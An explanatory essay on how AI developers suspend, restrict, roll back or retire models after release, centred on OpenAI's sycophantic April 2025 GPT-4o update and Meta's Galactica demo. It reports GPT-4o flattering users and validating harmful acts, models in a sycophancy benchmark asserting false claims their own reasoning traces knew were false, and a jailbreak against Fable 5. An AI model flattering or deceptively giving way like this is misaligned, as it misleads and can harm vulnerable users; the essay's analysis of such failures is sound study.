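# Pulling or rolling back AI models and features after public release

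## What it means to withdraw an AI product after release

Withdrawing an AI product means taking back all or part of it after release. A company may switch off one feature, restore an older version of a model, bar some groups of users, or close a model to everyone. Well-known cases include Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta put online in 2022 and soon took down, and Claude Fable 5, which its developer, Anthropic, disabled in June 2026 after an order from the US government.

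Withdrawing a product is different from withholding it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. No customer had built on that model, so OpenAI had nothing to withdraw.

The EU AI Act defines "withdrawal" more narrowly. Under Article 3, the term covers only measures that keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Disabling a system that organisations already use, or taking it out of service, is a "recall". Removing a chatbot feature overnight would probably be closer to a recall under these definitions, though almost nobody in the industry talks that way.

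### Hosted models and open weights

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces from a given input. A developer's options after release depend mostly on who holds that file.

A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls. Users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. Every request passes through the developer's system, so a change there affects all users at once, and the developer can stop responding to requests altogether.

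Open weights are model files that anyone can download and then run without further contact with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable models, lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, cap the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

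*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between withdrawing hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a hosted model in ChatGPT, after an update turned out badly. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

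Taking down open weights can still help. A developer can delete its own download page, as some have, and sharing sites can remove their copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant barrier for many casual misusers. Determined ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, a corrected version of an open model protects only the people who choose to install it. Strictly speaking, then, a developer can switch off only a hosted model.

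Sometimes several companies have to act before a model is fully withdrawn. Anthropic offers its Claude models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that partner-operated platforms set their own retirement dates, so a model can be retired on one service while it still runs on another. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, therefore advises developers to keep control over access and to take particular care where a partner holds the weights.

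### Suspension, rollback, restriction and retirement

A suspension is a withdrawal that the developer announces as temporary, like Google's 2024 pause on generating images of people in its Gemini chatbot. A rollback replaces a new model version with the previous one, as OpenAI did in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that an update had made the model overly flattering. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests.) A restriction leaves the product running but bars some users, requests or places, as when Anthropic began blocking one more type of cybersecurity request to Fable 5. Retirement is the planned end of an old model, usually because a newer one replaces it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026 and pointed customers to Claude Sonnet 5.5.

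Some cases fit more than one category. In July 2026 Meta removed a feature of the image generator Muse Image that let people use photos from public Instagram accounts as material for AI-generated images. The removal restricted Muse Image but ended the feature itself. The order against Fable 5 was on paper a restriction, since it barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

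Retirement differs somewhat from the other forms of withdrawal because it follows a schedule. The others usually follow an event such as press coverage, a lawsuit or an official order. In Anthropic's schedule, a "legacy" model gets no more updates, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a "retired" model fail. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Sonnet 4.5 users got 61 days, while Fable 5 users got no such notice.

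Retirement does not always end access to a model. Anthropic has formally retired Claude Opus 3, a March 2024 model with devoted users, but has kept it available to paying subscribers of its chat service. The company has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models over the long term.

### The tools, from lightest to heaviest

The smallest intervention is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A developer can make the change within hours, without retraining the model. For example, Anthropic added a short notice about the June suspension of Fable 5 to a Claude prompt because the suspension happened after the model's training data ended. The prompt also included an instruction to confirm the facts if a user asks (Willison, 2026). OpenAI used the same method as a stopgap for GPT-4o. Such an edit doesn't change the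 model's weights, so any tendency learned in training remains.

The next component is a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a particular jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some of this is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a prompt that gets slightly past the filter still reaches only harmless material.

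A developer can block a request to one model and still have another model answer it. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer for that purpose.

Barring groups of users is a heavier step, and it works only if the developer knows who its users are. That is hardest for people who reach a model through some other company's app. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish a blocklist, which shuts out named users or groups, from an allowlist, which names those who may stay. With an allowlist ready in advance, a developer could close a model to the public and keep it running for, say, an emergency service. The same authors describe a range of partial limits that a developer can combine with either list:

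- a cap on the number of prompts per hour;
- a shorter context window, which is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once;
- a ban on high-stakes uses;
- a block on the model's use of other software, such as a web browser.

Restoring an earlier version changes the product for every user. It works only if the older version is still available and free of the fault. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer who is unsure whether older versions share the fault may have to withdraw several versions at once. Restoration can also be slow. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o without destabilising the service.

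The last resort is to close access entirely. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish several measures that people often group together as "shutdown": taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its associated data, and barring any new release until an independent review approves it. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 was of the mildest kind, since the company kept the model and reopened access 19 days later.

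Closing a model is more drastic than improving its safeguards, but it can be quicker. Anthropic closed Fable 5 in hours, whereas a better classifier was ready only when the model came back. Closure is drastic because it can break every application that depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. They note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, before much else had come to depend on either. They worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model once it is built into many other products.

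### Five dates for measuring a withdrawal

Five dates make it possible to compare one case with another:

1. Launch, when the public could first use the product.
2. First public evidence of the problem, meaning the earliest post, article or finding that an outsider could have read.
3. The developer's first step to limit the problem, however small.
4. Full removal, when the last users lose the faulty version or feature.
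5. Return, if there is one.

Response time runs from the first public evidence of a flaw to the product's withdrawal. Measuring from other dates can make the same company look quick or slow. Suppose a developer launches an image tool on March 1. A researcher posts proof of a serious flaw on March 10, a newspaper covers it on March 20, and the developer switches the tool off on March 21. The company took one day to act counting from the newspaper story, eleven from the researcher's post, and twenty from launch. The eleven-day figure is the fairest because the company couldn't be expected to react before the flaw had shown itself, and the flaw was already public when the newspaper covered it.

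Companies naturally measure their response time from when they became sure of a fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) puts the first fix to GPT-4o on the same day the fault became clear to the company, three days after the rollout began. Signs of a problem can appear even earlier, though outsiders learn of them only later, if at all. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off.

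Journalists' round figures need checking too. Stan (2026) wrote in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that Meta's Instagram feature "lasted a week". But the feature launched on Tuesday, July 7, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026), and Meta dropped it that Friday, according to Veiga's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). It therefore lasted three days, and because that is so short, an error of four days more than doubles the figure.

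The date of return can be just as hard to define, because access often comes back in stages. Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, reopened to a set of US organisations from June 26, 2026. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1 and to those of its cloud partners afterwards.

### What people disagree about

Most of the argument over withdrawals is about what causes them and how valuable they are. Defenders of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing AI systems in steps and correcting them based on real use, take the optimistic view. OpenAI argued after the GPT-4o episode that tests before launch will always miss something and that real use helps to find it. O'Brien and colleagues agree, but they ask more of developers, who they say should have triggers, staff and fallback systems ready before anything goes wrong.

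Sceptics suspect that companies mainly reverse releases that embarrass them. If so, a problem's visibility (how widely people see and discuss it) would predict withdrawals better than its severity (how many people it harms, how seriously, and whether the harm can be undone). Stan's examples from the summer of 2026 fit this view, including an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted one day.

Another explanation is that companies withdraw AI products mainly because of legal risk. The best evidence for this comes from companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship, romance or role-play, and whose makers have faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers. On this view, a company acts when a court might make it pay, even if reports of harm have been public for some time.

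Or perhaps withdrawal depends on who complains. Performers and studios have unions, lawyers and contracts to offer or refuse, which ordinary users lack. Before Meta withdrew its Instagram feature, the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their account settings. But Veiga also describes a flurry of posts from users worried about their privacy, so that case alone can't show whose objection mattered.

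Whether governments should be able to order a withdrawal is a separate question. Anthropic complied with the order against Fable 5 but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic still accepts that governments should have the power to block unsafe deployments, but asks for a transparent and fair process, set out in statute, with each decision based on technical facts. The dispute over Fable 5 was about how much evidence an order needs.

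Some people think abrupt removal is itself harmful. A business's software may stop working, and a researcher may lose the model halfway through a study. Some users are attached to a particular model's manner, and Anthropic concedes in its advice to them that no workaround fully reproduces the experience of talking to it.

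## The case for correcting models after release: OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The argument for iterative deployment depends on a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, the only way to prepare is to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, so the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI instead describes progress as gradual and says developers make the next system safe by learning how people use the current one. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

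For a single update, the argument is that real use reveals faults that pre-launch tests miss, and that the developer can then correct a hosted model within days and apply the lesson to the next version. As long as each release goes only a little beyond the last, the mistakes should stay small enough to correct.

OpenAI does not extend this approach to every possible model. If a future model's risks outweigh its benefits, the company might test it in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed but not the model itself. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, that the statement still subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer who followed such a rule would depend heavily on being able to fix problems after release.

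About seven weeks after Brundage's complaint, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that tested the ability to correct a model after release. The conditions were about as favourable as they get, because OpenAI hosted the model and still had the previous version, and users complained loudly from the first day.

### From launch to rollback

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the April 2025 update came about. Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried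 those on some users. The clear favourite was a version known inside the company as HH.

OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday, April 25. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it had improved both intelligence and personality. Users disagreed almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* described more serious cases, in which the chatbot reassured people who told it that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

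OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took a day. When a CNN (2025) reporter then asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, it replied that there is no evidence that any human is literally a deity.

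About five days passed between the first users receiving HH and the last users losing it. This supports well one claim in the case for iterative deployment, that a developer can fix a hosted model quickly. The episode gives less support to the other steps of the argument because of how OpenAI trained and tested the update.

### How user feedback changed the training

OpenAI starts from a base model trained on a very large body of text. It then trains the model to imitate good answers, some written by people and some by other models. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system rates each one and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of response more likely.

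The rating combines weighted reward signals that measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The HH update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

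For example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The existing signals together score the candid answer higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one higher. The scores are invented and range from 0 to 10.

| Rating (invented numbers) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing signals alone | 8.0 | 6.0 |
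| Thumbs signal alone | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Combined, thumbs signal weighted at 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Combined, thumbs signal weighted at 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

At a weight of 40%, the flattering answer scores higher overall, although both answers' scores on the existing signals are unchanged. The two answers tie at a weight of about 29%. Repeated over many prompts, a small advantage like this teaches the model to flatter in general.

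In the 20% row, the candid answer still wins, but its lead has shrunk from 2 points to 0.6. Another change that gave the flattering answer one extra point would now reverse the result, though it would not have done so before. This fits OpenAI's early assessment of the update, which combined the thumbs data with changes to memory (ChatGPT's use of a person's earlier conversations) and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model more flattering.

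Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler diagnosis. They report that the teams that examined HH on the Monday concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's two explanations also differ slightly. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a routine part of shaping its models, while the second describes a signal that this update introduced. Neither gives the weights, so outsiders can't work out how much each change contributed to the fault.

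The general mechanism is well understood, though. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models exploit quirks in their human evaluators, so their responses look better without being better. People often like answers that are bad for them, and a thumbs-up records only that they liked the answer.

### Why OpenAI's review let the update through

OpenAI checked HH in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat performance. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, with some questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In A/B tests, a small share of users received the new version while the rest kept the old one. Finally, staff who specialise in model behaviour talked with HH at length, which the company calls a "vibe check".

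The offline results looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B tests, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Only the vibe check, based on testers' impressions, raised doubts. OpenAI went with the offline and A/B results, a decision it has since called wrong.

Accounts differ on how much the testers noticed. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. They also cite three employees who said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. If their report is right, human testing caught the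 fault before launch and the company released the update anyway. OpenAI's account is more favorable to iterative deployment, because it suggests that only wider use could have made the fault clear.

Even by OpenAI's own account, the fault was foreseeable. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, yet OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Suitable tests were available, including one Anthropic had developed in 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which surveys the research, describes early work by Perez and colleagues showing that larger language models more often repeat the answer a user prefers, and Sharma and colleagues' later study of sycophancy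 in five AI assistants.

The A/B tests are a harder problem for the argument that real use reveals faults, because people in those tests were using HH for their own purposes and the results favoured the launch. After April 25 the model had more users, but OpenAI also received a different kind of evidence. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, whereas people who shared screenshots of absurd answers to ridicule them were judging the model as a whole. Whether real use reveals faults therefore depends on what the developer measures, and OpenAI was measuring something that rewarded the fault.

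### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI's first account promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight, to steer the model away from sycophancy in training, and to let people choose among several default personalities. The second, published on May 2, went further:

- OpenAI would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.
- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would block a launch over qualitative doubts even if the A/B results looked good.
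- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise about personalities, which is the easiest one to check. By November 2025, users could choose settings such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

Decent evidence also suggests that OpenAI applied the lesson to its next model. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had designed some of the changes to minimise sycophancy. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the specific condition, but it still missed harmful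 patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises, but weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

The promise to block launches is much harder to judge, because a launch that a company cancels over its testers' unease will usually leave no public trace. It matters more than the other promises, since missing data was only part of what went wrong in April. Somebody also had to decide whose judgement counted, and a new test doesn't settle that. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs data in training. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may help, depending on how the company measures it. People came back to HH more often, so a measure based on whether users return would have favoured it too.

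OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. The people who must now be willing to block a popular model therefore work under a target that such a model would help them meet, though none of this proves that OpenAI broke its promises.

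### What the rollback left in place

A few days after the rollback, Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether the problem was gone. Adler accepts that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but worries that preventing this kind of misbehaviour may be far harder than adding the missing test.

There was good reason to doubt that the rollback had fully fixed the sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI went no further back because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. Rolling back a model restores everything in the earlier version, including its faults. OpenAI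 described GG as more balanced, which was presumably true in comparison with HH, the version it had withdrawn. GG then remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it more than three months later.

OpenAI had received signs of trouble with these earlier versions before HH existed. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and material exploiting children, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

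These emails point to a weakness in relying on complaints to correct models. The people who complained about HH could see that it was flattering them, but those it harmed most might well have been delighted with it. Someone who believes a chatbot's claim that he has made a historic discovery has no reason to press thumbs-down, and may write to the chief executive to praise the product. Complaints can get embarrassing flattery removed within a weekend while less obvious flattery remains and still earns good ratings.

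Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. This is a journalists' tally, so it can't be used to estimate how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI's own analysis of a sample of conversations, done after the release of GPT-5, found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. It also found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. These figures include signs of distress or attachment whatever their cause.

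Most of the lawsuits over GPT-4o also concern more than the April update. The best known is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. According to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), he died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the withdrawn update could not have contributed to his death. If ChatGPT did contribute, earlier versions were involved, probably including the one OpenAI restored at the end of the month. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the parents' argument that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, since it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. After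 the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

More suits followed in November 2025, when two legal groups sued on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The plaintiffs in another suit, over a murder and suicide in Connecticut, claim that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch a day before Google. If these plaintiffs are right, GPT-4o's design was faulty from the start, and no version that OpenAI might have restored would have been safe enough.

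A judge in San Francisco has agreed to bring twelve such suits before one court, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suits, says in its *Case Update* that they all allege GPT-4o is a defective product. Coordination does not decide whether that claim is true. A federal judge separately declined in April 2026 to pause a suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases that it expects to join the coordinated group. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two come from people who say ChatGPT led them into psychosis.

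The litigation may produce better evidence than anything now public, because courts can examine a user's full conversations and the company's internal messages. For now, the suits and the newspaper investigation suggest that OpenAI removed the worst version quickly but left a milder form of the same problem in place for months.

### Sycophancy in later models

If releasing and correcting models gradually makes them safer, sycophancy should have become a smaller problem by 2026. GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o, which fits this prediction, but newer models still show a lot of sycophancy in tests.

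*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a model keeps to a correct position while a user keeps disagreeing. A second language model played a confidently mistaken user who never gave in and made a new one-sentence argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the rest asked for advice based on a stereotype. A third model scored every reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0, and the researchers counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth.

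| Share of conversations ending in collapse | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include a few conversations (2% to 8%, depending on the model) in which the model never gave the right answer. In many of the others, it apparently still had the right answer when it gave way. Some models write a reasoning trace, a working text, before they reply. Among the collapses that Tang and colleagues could analyse using these traces, the trace still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro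 correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12 after describing agreement as a lie in its trace.

Few real users are as stubborn as the simulated one, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The researchers did not test GPT-4o, so their results can't show whether models have improved since April 2025.

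They do show how much a test's design affects its results. A developer that ran only five-turn conversations would have found no collapses when GPT-5.6 Terra faced stereotypes, but a fifth of 25-turn conversations produced them. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise to test for sycophancy before launch and still miss a good deal of it. The Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 weakest in long conversations, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can fail in them.

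Giving in to pressure is a somewhat different fault from HH's unprompted praise. Research on personal advice is closer to what went wrong in April 2025. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check real conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position and give only the praise an idea deserved. In figures Willison quoted in May 2026, the classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These are a company's measurements of its own product, and they depend on what the classifier counts as sycophancy. But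 the method doesn't rely on complaints, so it is better suited than thumbs-up data to finding flattery that people enjoy.

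## The claim that ridicule, not harm, forces withdrawals: Meta's Galactica

OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in 2025 after a weekend of users mocking the new one. This fits the sceptics' view that embarrassment drives withdrawals. If they are right, companies should withdraw a product soon after the mockery starts, and keep one with similar faults as long as people like it.

Galactica seems to fit both predictions. Meta closed the public demo about two days after opening it, while jokes about it were spreading and before anyone had shown that it had caused harm. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced false statements, and kept it online.

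### What Galactica was

Galactica is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe training it on 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 83% came from 48 million scientific papers, and most of the rest came from computer code and reference works. They chose this material because models trained on unfiltered web text may repeat the web's misinformation and bias.

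Galactica's results were good for 2022. It got 68.2% of a set of scientific equations right, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM. But it still got nearly a third of the equations and nearly four-fifths of the mathematics problems wrong.

Meta made bold promises for Galactica. Taylor and colleagues expected language models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". The launch announcement, which Greene (2022) reproduces, said the model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and generate wiki articles. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that a user could type some text and get back a paper with references and formulas.

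The team knew about Galactica's main weakness and acknowledged in its paper that a model may hallucinate, blending facts together and producing false ones. The demo's website had a similar warning, but *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022) notes that it came at the bottom of a long explanation of how good Galactica was.

### Two days online

The demo opened on Tuesday, November 15, 2022. Anyone could enter a title and get an article, and people began sharing absurd ones the same day. *Next Into the AI Woodchipper* (2022), a MetaFilter forum discussion started that afternoon, began with a scientific comparison of deflector shields and proton torpedoes. Other users got Galactica to describe land squids and name 29 as the highest prime number, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

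Some of the results were nastier. Greene, a journalist, used the demo to generate research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass and a wiki entry on the benefits of suicide. The demo's content filter worked badly. It rejected the queries "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", although scholars have written a great deal about all three, but it did not stop another user from getting instructions for making a bomb.

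Many of these prompts invited nonsense, and LeCun dismissed them as casual misuse. But Galactica also failed at ordinary questions. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article by two researchers in The Conversation, reports that when they asked it to explain concepts from their own fields, it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. The blog AI Weirdness describes a test, run after the demo closed, of a downloadable version that was possibly weaker than the one Meta had put online. Asked for the maximum power of a certain kind of laser, the model gave a figure about a billion times too high.

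Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, November 17, according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*. Most sources say it lasted three days and some say two, probably because the demo was up for about two days but across three calendar dates.

Meta's statement thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now". The pause seems to have been permanent, since VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) still described the model as having survived in public for only three days. Meta did leave the models available to researchers, and people who had downloaded them could keep using them. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, asked what pausing the demo meant if the models remained available. One possible answer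 is that a researcher who installs a model is less likely to be fooled by it than a student who finds a text box online. But one would also expect a company that mainly wanted to end the ridicule to keep the models available.

### Whether Galactica was dangerous

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested Galactica on subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote. Black expected such text to slip into real scientific submissions, where it would be hard to detect. The Decoder's *Danger to science* reports that he also worried that a model might credit real scientists with papers that don't exist, and that other authors might copy those references into their own work. Black did not think a warning about hallucination was enough to prevent this.

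Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised a more basic objection in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica* (Bender and Hanna, 2022), a podcast recorded six days after the closure. She argued that Meta had mistaken the form of research for its content. A model trained to predict words learns what a paper looks like, and she thought it odd to evaluate it by checking how often its statements happen to be true. Bender and Chirag Shah, who studies information retrieval, had already published a paper against using language models as search engines. Bender also asked whether Meta had studied any users, and whether a tired researcher writing in a second language just before a deadline would notice that the generated text didn't match what they meant.

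Bender was irritated with Black too. She and others had warned for years that language models could harm people, for example by reproducing racism, and she suspected that some scientists became alarmed only when the models threatened science. If she is right, the reaction to Galactica depended on who felt threatened as well as on how serious the threat was.

LeCun kept asking the critics to show him the harm. He argued that if language models could easily flood the world with disinformation, it would have happened already. Alex Hanna, a sociologist and Bender's co-host, answered with the case of a Palestinian man whom police detained after automatic translation turned his "good morning" on Facebook into a threat. That case shows real harm from language software, but it provides little evidence about whether fake papers would damage science.

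*Who killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) reports that LeCun returned to the argument in August 2024, saying that language models had not hurt scientific publishing, contrary to the critics' predictions, and if anything had helped it. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted the collapse of publishing, but a weaker one to Black's specific prediction, because false passages and invented references could get into many papers without destroying the system.

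The dispute was partly about the burden of proof, with LeCun wanting evidence of harm before a withdrawal and the critics wanting evidence of usefulness and safety before a release. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, took a position between them in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). He praised the technical work and saw exciting uses for it, but also a risk of large-scale fakery. He would have preferred Meta to try the model with a limited group and assess the benefits and harms before opening it to everyone. He also asked for less vitriol towards the researchers and credited them with responding quickly to objections.

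Ng's suggestion seems procedurally sensible to me, but Meta would have learned little from a small trial about how strangers on Twitter would treat the model.

### Who closed the demo, and why

Three people from Meta have given different explanations for the closure. In January 2023 LeCun said that the Galactica team had made the decision alone, to protect its members' mental health, with no interference from management or public relations staff. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* quotes him blaming a Twitter backlash and "knee-jerk prophecies of impending doom, fueled by anti-Meta prejudice".

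Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat later that year that Meta had withdrawn Galactica "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said that Galactica was a research project with a low-key release, and that people had wrongly expected a finished product. Her account is hard to reconcile with Meta's announcement, which said Galactica could solve maths problems and write wiki articles. She conceded that Meta had misjudged expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use.

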